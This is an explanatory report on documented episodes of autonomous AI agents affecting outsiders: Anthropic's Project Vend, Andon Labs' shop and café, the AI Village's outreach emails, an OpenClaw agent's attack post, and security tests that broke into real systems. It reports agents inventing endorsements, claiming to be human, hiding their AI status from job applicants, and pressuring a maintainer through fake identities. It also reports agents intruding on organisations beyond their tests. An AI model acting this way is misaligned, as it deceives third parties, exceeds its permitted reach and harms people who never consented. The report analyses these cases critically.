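# Real-world episodes of autonomous AI agents affecting people outside their tasks

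## Which agents and which people are these episodes about?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, that runs in a loop with tools such as an email account, a web browser or a code editor. It acts over many steps without a person approving each one. Since 2025, companies, a non-profit organisation, a government institute and at least one anonymous individual have given such agents real accounts and open-ended goals. Some of the agents affected people outside these projects. They sent thank-you letters to programmers who did not want them and made false claims to charities. One published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, and others broke into organisations' computers during security tests.

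### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces more text. On its own it cannot send a message, open a file or remember earlier sessions. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the tools, the memory and the schedule. When the model writes a request in an agreed format, such as a search query or a message with an address, the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the result and writes its next step. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. Researchers call this the chain of thought and often read it afterwards to work out why an agent did what it did.

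OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that people run on their own computers, is a convenient example because its parts are plain text files, which OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists. SOUL.md holds the agent's persona, tone and boundaries. This kind of text is called a persona file. AGENTS.md holds operating instructions, and USER.md describes the person the agent works for. MEMORY.md and a set of dated daily logs are memory files, notes that the agent writes and rereads to carry information from one session to the next. Other scaffolds preserve information in other ways. Anthropic, an AI company, explains that the shopkeeping agent in its Project Vend experiment had note-keeping tools because the shop's full history would have overwhelmed the context window, the amount of text that a model can process at one time.

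An OpenClaw agent can rewrite all of these files, including its own instructions and persona. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer whose rejection of some code led to the attack, quotes a line from the default SOUL.md, "This file is yours to evolve." After a few weeks, an agent may be running on text that its operator didn't write and perhaps hasn't read.

The remaining part is the schedule, which *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes for OpenClaw. In that study, twenty researchers spent two weeks probing six OpenClaw agents in a laboratory. A "heartbeat" starts the agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist. Separate scheduled jobs start it at set times, such as seven each morning for a briefing. OpenClaw's default instructions also list work the agent may do without asking, such as uploading its own changes to a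 code project, and suggest that it contact its owner after more than eight hours of silence.

In practice the laboratory agents were much less independent than this suggests. They seldom used the schedule to pursue a goal on their own and kept asking for instructions, even when the researchers had told them to act autonomously. Scheduled tasks often failed to start, and people initiated most of the actions. Shapira and colleagues place their agents at level two on a scale of autonomy from zero to five. An agent at that level can send email or run commands unaided, but it does not reliably recognise when a task is beyond its competence and a person should take over.

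### One email, from goal to inbox

An operator is the person or organisation that sets up an agent, gives it its goal and can stop it. In an invented example, an operator wants speakers for a free evening class on local history.

1. The operator types the goal, "find six speakers for the autumn", and gives the agent a mailbox. One more sentence here could limit the agent to people who have agreed to hear from it.
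2. At two in the afternoon the schedule starts the agent. The scaffold joins the persona file, the instructions, the memory files and the goal into one text and passes it to the model. The operator is out. She could have set the agent to run only while she was at her desk.
3. The model requests a web search and, from the results, picks out a retired teacher whose address is on a parish website. Anyone following the log could stop the agent now.
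4. The model drafts a letter, which states wrongly that two other speakers have agreed to come, and requests that the scaffold send it. A scaffold can hold outgoing messages until the operator approves them. This one passes the letter straight to the mail server.
5. The teacher opens the letter. She is the first human being to read it, and nobody can take it back.
6. The agent writes in its memory file: "Teacher contacted. Two speakers confirmed." Tomorrow's session starts from that note, so tomorrow's letters may repeat the false claim as a fact, unless the operator reads the file and corrects it.

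Real operators have differed widely in which of these checks they kept. The email tool in Project Vend could not send real mail. Messages to wholesalers went to Andon Labs, the AI safety company that ran the shop with Anthropic, and nobody told the agent that Andon Labs was playing the wholesaler. The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat room and pursue open-ended goals. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that Claude agents there had tried to send about 300 emails, most of them to addresses that did not exist, before the staff noticed. The staff have since added an instruction against unsolicited messages, which is a check at the first step. The anonymous operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Shambaugh, waived approval. In a statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator says that when the agent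 reported a comment on its code, they usually answered "you respond, dont ask me".

An agent can also seem to act on its own initiative when it is following an instruction that someone typed days earlier. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a web page from the laboratory behind *Agents of Chaos*, introduces an agent called Mira that began by "cold-emailing everyone in the lab before anyone told me to stop". Shapira and colleagues write that the researchers had told the agents to send greeting emails to lab members and had supplied the names. If both accounts describe the same emails, the idea came from the researchers, and the agents' own contribution was to look for the addresses.

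### The people around an agent

An agent's principals are the people whose instructions it should follow, namely its operator and any users the operator has given access. The provider is the company that supplies the model, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. It shapes the agent's behaviour through training, but someone else usually runs the agent. A third party is a person or organisation that the agent affects but that is not one of its principals and did not agree to deal with it.

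Current software enforces these distinctions poorly. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* carried out most requests from people who were not their owners, and one gave a non-owner a file listing 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him. So "principal" describes whom an agent should obey, which may differ from whom it does obey.

The third-party group consists of people who did not consent to dealing with an AI agent. It excludes the Anthropic employees who bought from the Project Vend shop, because they knew they were dealing with an AI, and the twenty researchers, because they had volunteered. It includes Rob Pike, co-creator of the Go programming language, who received a thank-you letter from an AI Village agent at Christmas 2025 and had never had anything to do with the project. Rich Hickey published an angry open letter, *Thanks AI!*, in reply to a similar message signed "Claude Haiku 4.5".

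An agent can also harm people without contacting them, by describing them in public, as MJ Rathbun did with Shambaugh on its blog. Intrusions can be even harder to notice. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models got into the systems of three organisations during tests. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions.

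Some people are affected because they have to clean up afterwards. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, had to close the hole that an intruding agent system had used, rebuild the compromised machines and replace credentials. It also called in outside forensic specialists and the police. After a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) went wrong, staff at GitHub, a site where programmers develop software together, helped remove what the agents had left there, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The same person can be affected in more than one of these ways. Shambaugh, already the subject of the blog post, spent the next days talking to reporters and correcting the coverage.

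Some of the episodes involve maintainers, the people, often volunteers, who look after a software project's code. They accept or close pull requests, which are changes to the project that outsiders can propose. Shambaugh does this for matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) calls the reviewing a "thankless task". Maintainers are exposed because their job involves reading what strangers send. A maintainer was also the target in the AISI test, where an agent invented several online identities to press them into approving malicious code.

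### What counts as a field episode

A field episode is a documented case in which an agent acted on real people or real systems. In a controlled study, researchers fix the situation, repeat it and compare conditions, usually with simulated people. Andon Labs has used both approaches for the same job. In Vending-Bench, models run a simulated vending business, while Project Vend put a model in charge of an actual refrigerator in Anthropic's San Francisco office. *Agents of Chaos* falls somewhere between. It used real machines and mailboxes, but volunteers played the strangers, and one test used an invented owner with invented bank details.

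Tekofsky calls the events of the AI Village existence proofs, meaning single cases that show something can happen but not how often or why. Calculating a rate requires the total number of runs, agents or messages, which is available for the test accidents but for few field episodes. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Anthropic found intrusions in 6 of 141,006, though the two organisations counted over very different sets of tests.

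Field episodes fall into three kinds, and each leaves its own sort of record.

In a public experiment, a named operator puts an agent among real people to see what it does and publishes the result. The AI Village has the fullest record of any operator here, since anyone can read the agents' chat logs, memory and chain of thought on its website. Outsiders can also investigate, as Willison did when he traced the letter to Pike back to the Village and to Sage, the non-profit that built it. Project Vend is harder to check, because readers have to rely on Anthropic's narrative and the excerpts it chose. Both operators have an interest in how their experiments are seen. A mocking Gizmodo article reports that Sage's director conceded Pike's "strong negative experience" but defended the value of watching the agents. Anthropic sells the model that ran its shop, and it concluded that AI middle managers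 were plausibly on the horizon. It also published a long list of the shopkeeper's mistakes, and those admissions deserve more trust than the forecast because they went against the company's interest.

In a privately run open deployment, somebody starts an agent for themselves and lets it act on the ordinary internet. The evidence is whatever the agent left in public, the victim's account and, if the operator comes forward, the operator's account. In the MJ Rathbun case, nobody outside can verify the operator's statement or the persona file that came with it, and the only activity logs available are of the agent's actions on GitHub. Shambaugh notes that the operator has a reason to play down their own part, and he puts the chance that a person directed or faked the attack at one in four. Press retellings need the most care. 404 Media complains that such agents are "overhyped and misrepresented",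 and Ars Technica withdrew an article on the case after printing quotations from Shambaugh that an AI had made up.

The third kind is a test that reached real systems. Developers and government institutes test models' hacking ability with exercises, often a "capture the flag" task in which the agent must find a hidden piece of information on a practice network. In several cases in 2026, the agents acted on real computers instead. The main record is usually a report by the organisation that ran the test, drawn from transcripts that outsiders mostly cannot see. Anthropic promised to release one transcript, lightly redacted, and held back the rest to protect the organisations concerned. Victims who did not notice the intrusion can add little, but Hugging Face, the exception, published its own account on 16 July 2026, before it knew whose agents had broken in. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that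 the models were its own.

These incidents are also reported by organisations with an interest in how they are interpreted. Anthropic judges its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, which reflects better on its product, but it also discloses that one model kept attacking after recognising that its target was real. AISI does not sell models, but it designed the test that went wrong and presents the result as the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover. Both have approached METR, an independent evaluation organisation, about an outside review.

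The table lists the main episodes with the most first-hand account of each.

| Date | Agent | Operator | People affected | Best source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March to 1 April 2025 | "Claudius", the Project Vend shopkeeper (Claude Sonnet 3.7) | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Anthropic and Andon Labs staff | Anthropic |
| October to December 2025 | Claude agents in the AI Village | Sage | Charities and others who received outreach emails with false claims | Tekofsky |
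| Christmas 2025 | AI Village agents, including Claude Opus 4.5 | Sage | Rob Pike and other programmers | Willison |
| February 2026 | MJ Rathbun (OpenClaw, with several models) | Anonymous | Scott Shambaugh | Shambaugh |
| From April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal Anthropic model | Anthropic, with the test company Irregular | Three organisations, and the owners of 15 systems that ran a malicious package | Anthropic |
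| July 2026 | OpenAI models under test | OpenAI | Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 25 to 28 July 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI | An open-source maintainer and other GitHub users | AISI |

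## How did Anthropic's shopkeeping agent treat the people around it?

Project Vend is the earliest and mildest episode in the table. In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and a self-checkout iPad. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and kept the shop for about a month. It lost money, invented facts and, for part of a night and a morning, claimed to be human. Nearly everyone who dealt with it worked for one of the two companies and knew it was an AI. Andon Labs has since given similar agents a shop and a café that are open to the public, and these are a better guide to how such an agent treats strangers.

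### The first month

Claudius had to keep a small shop stocked, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. It was free to sell more unusual things than snacks and drinks. It could search the web for products, change the prices on the iPad and keep notes. Customers wrote to it on Slack, an office messaging service.

Claudius's email tool could not send real mail. Andon Labs secretly played the wholesaler, and its employees did the physical work, such as restocking, that Claudius requested by email. So no real wholesaler could receive a mistaken order, an angry message or a promise the shop couldn't keep. The experimenters were also misleading the agent about whom it was dealing with, which may have a bearing on what happened at the end of March.

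Customers mostly benefited from the shop's losses. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others ordered metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost. Anthropic reported that the steepest drop in the shop's net value came from a large purchase of cubes that Claudius offered below cost. Employees also talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One questioned the 25 per cent staff discount, since nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish the codes, but was offering them again within days. These customers were trying to make it misbehave, and it refused their orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

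For a time Claudius told customers to pay through an account it had made up on Venmo, an American payment app, which could have cost them money. Anthropic reports no lost payments, but it doesn't say whether anyone tried to pay or whether the invented account name belonged to a real user. If the name did, this was the only error of the first phase that could have affected someone outside the two companies.

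On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" at its supplier, Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius became hostile and threatened to look for other restocking services. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*. Andon Labs lost nothing, since Claudius had no working mailbox for contacting a competitor, but an employee had to put up with some unpleasant messages. An ordinary contractor might have lost a customer over the invented conversation.

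The next morning Claudius told customers it would deliver their products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes or carry parcels. They were baffled but knew Claudius was an AI, and Anthropic reports no harm. A customer who dealt with the shop only by phone or email might have stayed home to wait for the delivery.

Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff, though the limits of its email tool should have kept them from being delivered. Its notes soon described a meeting with security that had never happened, at which someone had supposedly explained that Claudius had been altered, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was a person. Claudius repeated this explanation to employees and went back to normal. Relying on a false memory ended the trouble this time, but the memory could as easily have accused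 someone.

Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode. It acknowledges that parts of the set-up were somewhat deceptive. For example, Claudius had been told it was using email when it was talking to people over Slack. Anthropic doesn't predict from this one example that the economy will be full of such identity crises, but it thinks this behaviour could distress the customers and colleagues of an agent in ordinary business. The agent's sudden suspicion of Andon Labs also reminded the company of laboratory findings about models so righteous that they could put legitimate businesses at risk.

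### More tools and a boss

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic gave Claudius a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser, and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could also create payment links, so that customers paid before it ordered. Anthropic still gave it no way to pay suppliers, so a person checked every purchase.

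Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business grew to two machines in San Francisco, one in New York and one in London. Anthropic attributes much of this improvement to procedure. In the first phase, Claudius answered requests immediately with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Later, its prompts made it look up the price and delivery time before replying. Customers paid more and waited longer, but Claudius's promises were more realistic.

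Anthropic also added two agents. Clothius designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other branded goods, and did well at it. Seymour Cash was the chief executive, meant to put pressure on Claudius and stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and free items by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable in spite of its chief executive. Cash was a poor check on Claudius because both ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same blind spots.

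Neither Claudius nor Cash noticed that a proposed onion contract was illegal. A product engineer asked whether Claudius would agree to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash was enthusiastic and drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price had moved by January. Another employee then told the agents about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law that bans contracts of this kind, and Cash cancelled the plan before anyone had signed anything.

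After an employee said that several people had taken items from the fridge without paying, Claudius asked which items were missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although it had no way of finding out who they were. It then asked the employee to become its security officer and began negotiating a wage, offering $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When a colleague objected that it had no authority to hire anyone, it replied that the chief executive would have to approve the matter anyway. Nobody worked at that wage or was accused of theft, but the agent had been ready to act against unidentified people on one person's word. On another occasion, it announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive, based on an unsupported claim about votes, and the people running the project had to step in.

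To test Claudius with customers it didn't control, Anthropic then gave the agent to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who tried the set-ups from both phases in their newsroom. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* quotes the newspaper's summary that the agent gave away a PlayStation and ordered a live fish. The reporters were outsiders, but they had agreed to take part and were trying to get things for free, and the losses again fell on the shop.

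Anthropic traces many of these failures to the models' training to be helpful, which led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. It also says the agents still needed a lot of human support, partly to get them out of awkward situations with customers. In the case of the onions and the job offer, that support came from whichever colleague happened to be reading the channel.

### A shop with employees

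Andon Market opened on 1 April 2026 in Cow Hollow, an expensive shopping district of San Francisco. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock and the opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It follows the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. Unlike Claudius, it could deal directly with people who had never heard of the experiment.

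The agent, Luna, made mistakes that hurt the people around it from the start. SFist (2026), a local news site, reported that Luna forgot to schedule any staff for opening day, and an April SFist headline said that Luna paid its female employees less. Luna had only two or three employees, so a difference in pay could have many causes and can't establish a pattern.

The best-documented event is the August dismissal of an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, leaving the shop closed for hours. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It issued warnings and arranged extra training but took no formal step. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) adds details from Andon Labs' blog post. The employee asked to go and buy snacks on the company card, Luna agreed and then changed its mind, and the employee bought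 them anyway. On another day, Luna told the employee to "STOP" because their departure would have left the shop unattended.

Andon Labs then asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended parting ways. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. According to Pirate Wires (2026), Luna thought the news was best delivered in a conversation. Andon Labs announced that, as far as it knew, this was the first time an AI boss had fired a person. This overstates what Luna did. It had tolerated the employee's lateness for months, and it decided only after Andon Labs had directed it to the relevant rule and asked a question that the rule more or less answered. Barmann also had the impression that people had led Luna to the decision.

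Was the employee treated badly? On the published facts, a human manager would probably have acted sooner, and Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, says the same. Dagens PS's *Kom för sent till jobbet* reports that the company could have overruled an illegal or unethical decision and saw no reason to overrule this one. But these facts come from the employer, and the worker Pirate Wires interviewed was a colleague who had stayed on. He called it "the easiest job I've ever had", described his manager as "a damn near non-entity", and was more worried that Luna couldn't run the shop at a profit.

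Much of the staff's protection comes from the legal arrangement. Andon Labs is the formal employer and guarantees their pay, so nobody's livelihood depends on the agent's judgement alone. A less careful operator could leave that protection out, and the good experience of Andon Labs' employees is little evidence of how such an operator's workers would fare. Petersson worries that developers increasingly train models to be "more ruthless and follow goals", as he told the magazine Inc., which Barmann quotes. Luna was already quick to recommend a replacement, who was possibly underqualified and had missed the first interview.

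### A café with suppliers

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm on 18 April 2026 and put an agent named Mona, which initially ran on Google's Gemini model, in charge. Its instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Mona had a budget of about $21,000. It arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers and advertised for baristas on LinkedIn. It also read the CVs, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers itself (Fortune, 2026).

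The trouble was mostly a nuisance for the baristas. PC Gamer, drawing on a report by the Associated Press, says that Mona often messaged them outside working hours. Some days it ordered far too much bread and other days none, so the café had no sandwiches to sell. In its first week of stocktaking, it ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, it suggested a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. They eventually displayed its stranger purchases to customers on a shelf called the "Hall of Shame".

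*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how its agent Mona treated suppliers and officials. After a mistake, Mona often sent suppliers several emails with the subject line "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change the order. It also applied to the police for a permit for outdoor tables, enclosing a sketch of a street it had never seen. The police sent the sketch back for revision, and the permit eventually came through. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames the repeated purchases on the limits of the context window, because the agent no longer knows it placed an order once that order has dropped out of the window. Claudius had the same kind of trouble with its discount codes, but its forgetting hurt only the office shop, while Mona's suppliers had to deal with the cancellations.

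Mona reached the police through an online service that did not require BankID, the digital identity that Swedes use to sign contracts and deal with the state. An AI agent can't have one. According to *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026), an article on Andon Labs' ventures in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, Mona also signed a three-year fixed-price contract with Vattenfall without looking for the cheapest electricity, because Vattenfall did not require BankID. Identity checks kept the agent away from some organisations, so its business and its errors went to those that didn't check.

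Andon Labs later moved Mona to a model from OpenAI, but the café was still struggling in November. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports fewer than ten purchases on most days, and many days when the fees for running the model matched or exceeded revenue. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho sếp AI* (2026), a Vietnamese account, explains part of the reason. Over the summer Mona had noticed that unsold pastries were going to waste, so it stopped ordering pastries and fresh food altogether. Customers who came in for lunch left, and they couldn't complain to the manager because the wall telephone meant for that only repeated the opening hours. They lost a few minutes at most, but the baristas had to apologise for a decision they hadn't made.

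### Who knew that the manager was an AI?

Claudius claimed to be human even though everyone around it knew it was an AI. Luna mostly admitted to being an AI when asked, but many of the people it dealt with didn't know that they should ask.

Luna's job advertisements drew about a hundred applicants, according to Vedomosti, and it interviewed twenty of them by video call for five to fifteen minutes each. It did most of the talking. When one applicant asked why the employer's camera was off, Luna answered that it had no face because it was an AI. Many of the others came away believing they had spoken to a person. According to RetailWire, a trade publication, Luna said it didn't mention in the listing that it was an AI because this would confuse candidates and "likely deter good applicants". RetailWire says the omission may have been an ethics violation.

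That reason is worse than forgetfulness. If the fact would put off good applicants, then applicants care about it, and Luna withheld it for that reason. The harm to each person was small, perhaps half an hour and the chance to decline. But few other people in Andon Labs' ventures were denied a choice so directly, and none of the later safeguards on pay and dismissal could help the applicants who were turned down.

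Luna promoted its own role to customers. Andon Market's website called the shop "San Francisco's first AI-owned boutique" and carried a motto signed "Luna, Owner", although Andon Labs held the lease and employed the staff. A post in the agent's voice, *On Running a Real Business*, denied that there was "a team of engineers pulling levers behind a curtain", but the August dismissal shows that the engineers did sometimes intervene. Leaving out its role when recruiting and exaggerating it when selling both suited a business trying to hire people and attract attention. Neither account establishes whether the agent reasoned its way to this or simply followed the habits of ordinary advertising.

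A reporter for Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) found a logo, an awning and a few potted conifers outside the café, but nothing to show that no human was making the decisions. Business Today (2026) says that most customers didn't know this. This matters less than it did for the job applicants, since customers deal with a barista and rarely think about the manager.

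### The objection to these experiments

Willison enjoyed the stories about the eggs and the canned tomatoes, but he objects to involving people who had never opted in. He doesn't think it ethical to run experiments that "steal time from people", and he regards the emails to suppliers and the sketch sent to the police as much worse than the thank-you letter that an AI Village agent sent to Rob Pike. Pike received only one unwanted email, while the suppliers and the police had to do work. Willison proposes that a person approve any outgoing action that affects somebody else.

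The founders of Andon Labs argue on their blog, quoted in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), that AI-run businesses are coming regardless. They say they would rather go first "while monitoring every interaction" and measuring how much autonomy an agent can responsibly hold. The company goes further on its Y Combinator profile, where it calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage".

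Monitoring lets the operator learn from a bad email after the supplier has received it, while approval would stop it before it went out. Andon Labs' argument is a reason to run such experiments somewhere, but it doesn't explain why a Swedish supplier should have to deal with the agent's mistakes. The company could fairly answer that approval would spoil the measurement, since an agent isn't running a business if a person corrects its every message. Project Vend is a partial counterexample. Claudius wrote its emails freely, but they went to Andon Labs employees playing a wholesaler, and the experiment still revealed a long list of failures without bothering any real wholesalers. This was less realistic, because employees won't react as an annoyed wholesaler would, but that seems acceptable for most of what Andon Labs has found out so far. For example, the company didn't need to involve the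 real police to learn that an agent will draw a street it has never seen.

Little time was involved, and the company published these embarrassing mistakes itself. Unlike Anthropic, it doesn't sell the models at fault, so admitting the mistakes did it little harm. Barmann calls the San Francisco shop a marketing tool, and a "Hall of Shame" shelf is good publicity. The individual mistakes probably happened, since staff and reporters have seen many of the results. But the company depends partly on attention, so it has a reason to publish funny mistakes rather than, for example, one that left an applicant feeling cheated.

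### Colleagues and strangers

Claudius's customers in the office were unusual, which makes it hard to generalize to an agent dealing with strangers. They worked at an AI company and tried to trick the agent, so it probably gave away more than it would have to ordinary shoppers. Anthropic noticed that things improved partly because its staff had grown tired of pressing for deals. But the staff also knew what Claudius was, could correct it in a shared channel, and didn't depend on it for anything, so its false statements did less damage than they would have to someone who believed them.

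Luna and Mona repeated some of Claudius's mistakes. Claudius went back to discounts it had just abolished, Luna lost its own attendance policy, and Mona forgot what it had ordered. Claudius also invented a payment account, and Mona invented a street. Other behaviour did not carry over. Luna told an applicant who asked that it was an AI, and the accounts of the shop and the café are far more about stock, staff and costs than about customers talking the manager into giving things away. In the office, the agent's main weakness was helpfulness that people could exploit, while complaints elsewhere were more often that the agent contacted people too much or at the wrong time, or got its facts wrong.

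We can't attribute all of this to the change of audience, because the models and scaffolds changed too. Claudius began on Sonnet 3.7, Luna uses Sonnet 4.6, and Mona has run on models from two other companies. Another Andon Labs project shows how much the model alone can matter. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* describes stations run by Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, each with the same starting prompt, $20, and control over the music, finances and conversations with listeners. They became four very different broadcasters, from competent to "unhinged". An agent's good behavior in one shop is therefore weak evidence of how another agent would behave in the same shop, and even weaker evidence of how another would behave when writing to strangers.

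The trial in Anthropic's office shows the kinds of mistakes an agent makes better than it shows the harm they cause. Claudius's colleagues could point out an error on Slack, and even when the agent repeated it, they knew they were dealing with an AI. Somebody at Anthropic happened to know about a 1958 law on onions. But a supplier in Stockholm who opens the third "EMERGENCY" email of the morning knows only that a customer seems to be in trouble, and has to decide whether to stop the delivery van.

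## What did the AI Village's agents send to strangers?

An Andon Labs employee read Claudius's emails to wholesalers, but the agents in the AI Village could email people directly. Between September and December 2025 they wrote to professors, charities, games journalists and famous programmers who had no part in the project. Much of what they told the charities was false. The message that caused the most anger, a Christmas letter thanking the programmer Rob Pike for his work, seems to have been accurate.

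### How the Village works

Sage, the non-profit that operates the Village, runs one agent per model for months. Each agent has its own Linux computer, a Google account with an email address, and access to a group chat with the other agents. Staff post a goal in the chat, and the agents work on it for a few hours each weekday. By Tekofsky's count, 19 models worked on 16 goals between April and December 2025. They raised about $2,000 for charity, sold about $200 of their own merchandise, and brought 23 people to a San Francisco park for a performance of a story the agents had written.

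Sage's director, Adam Binksmith, explains in *How the AI Village works* (June 2026) that the agents work mostly by clicking and typing, and get a new screenshot after each action. Every 40 actions, the scaffold prompts the agent to write down whatever it wants to remember, adds the note to the agent's memory file and starts a new session. Every later prompt includes the file, even after the goal has changed. When the file grows too long, the agent has to shorten it.

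Staff try not to interfere. In a 20-hour week, they usually send one message setting the goal and one to four others. At first viewers could also write in the chat, but Sage closed it to them in summer 2025 to see what the agents would do without help.

The Village began with four agents. Binksmith counted more than 15 in June 2026, at a cost of about $10,000 a month, and by the autumn the main group had 27. They now work from nine to five. AI Digest's *GPT-5.5*, a profile on the project's website, includes that agent's memory file from 20 November 2026, when the goal was a live census of the world's AI agents, led by Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote to Pike, is still at work. Its own memory file, in AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5*, lists the same leaders and says that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the deciding vote. The episodes below all involve older models,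 from 2025.

### How a refusal became an endorsement

On 20 October 2025 the staff asked the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built a web tool that checks which benefits a person may be eligible for, and the Claude agents set out to promote it to charities by email. On 3 November the goal changed to creating a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle. The agents made a copy of Connections, a *New York Times* puzzle, and wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts about it.

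In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky found factual errors in most of the roughly 300 emails that four Claude models (Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 3.7 and Haiku 4.5) tried to send over two weeks. Only a few dozen reached a person, because the agents had invented so many of the addresses.

One charity answered: Heifer International, which works on hunger and poverty. Two of its staff wrote separately to Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, and both refused. In its chain of thought, Sonnet 4.5 considered what the polite tone might mean and concluded that "this shows they read and reviewed our tool". Heifer had only written that it couldn't accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex.

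Sonnet 4.5 then told the group chat that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it, and that this amounted to "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people already trust a product. The other agents accepted the report. Most of them had no way of knowing better, because Sonnet 4.5 was the one that had received the letter.

In its emails to other charities, Sonnet 4.5 went further and claimed that Heifer found the tool valuable. It told GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households, that Heifer had tested how fast the tool loaded, when o3, an OpenAI agent in the Village, had done the test. In another email, it attributed the test to Heifer's senior director.

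Opus 4.1 had also received a refusal and had understood it correctly. It then began mixing that refusal with Sonnet 4.5's "social proof", and tens of emails later it was describing the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally".

Tekofsky then found that Opus 4.1's memory file contained both Sonnet 4.5's claim about social proof and Opus 4.1's own note that Heifer had said no. Since the scaffold puts the file into every prompt, Opus 4.1 had the refusal in its prompt each time it wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool. A larger context window, which might have prevented the repeat orders at the Stockholm café, would not have stopped Opus 4.1 from sending this false claim to charities.

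Tekofsky suggests that this was doublethink, with the model holding two contradictory beliefs and not noticing. That may attribute more to the model than the evidence supports. The model was writing a promotional email and may have just used whichever of the two notes suited it. It isn't clear from the transcripts which explanation is better, but the second would also explain the puzzle-game emails, where no colleague had planted a false report. Most of the Claude agents wrote those emails accurately at first and began to invent things after five to ten of them. The table shows how far each agent went, by Tekofsky's account.

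| Agent | About the benefits tool | About the puzzle game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Heifer's senior director had tested it | The agent had followed a games channel "for years" |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Heifer had fully adopted it, and one or two other charities were joining | Major healthcare organisations across the country were using it |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Heifer had adopted it and saw potential for addiction recovery programmes | Invented testimonials and user numbers |
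| Claude Opus 4.1 | Heifer had validated it and was deploying it globally | Many teachers were using it in class |
| GPT-5 | False claims about Heifer of the same kind | Invented endorsements |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Truthful | Truthful |

Tekofsky says the Claude agents were "maybe" worse than the others, and that seems right. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each sent only seven emails, and o3 sent no outreach emails. The Claude agents mostly stayed accurate for their first five to ten emails about the game, so Gemini's seven truthful ones are weak evidence that it would have stayed truthful over fifty. GPT-5, however, was already inventing endorsements within its first seven. With only one agent per model, nobody can separate the model's habits from the effects of what had built up in that agent's memory.

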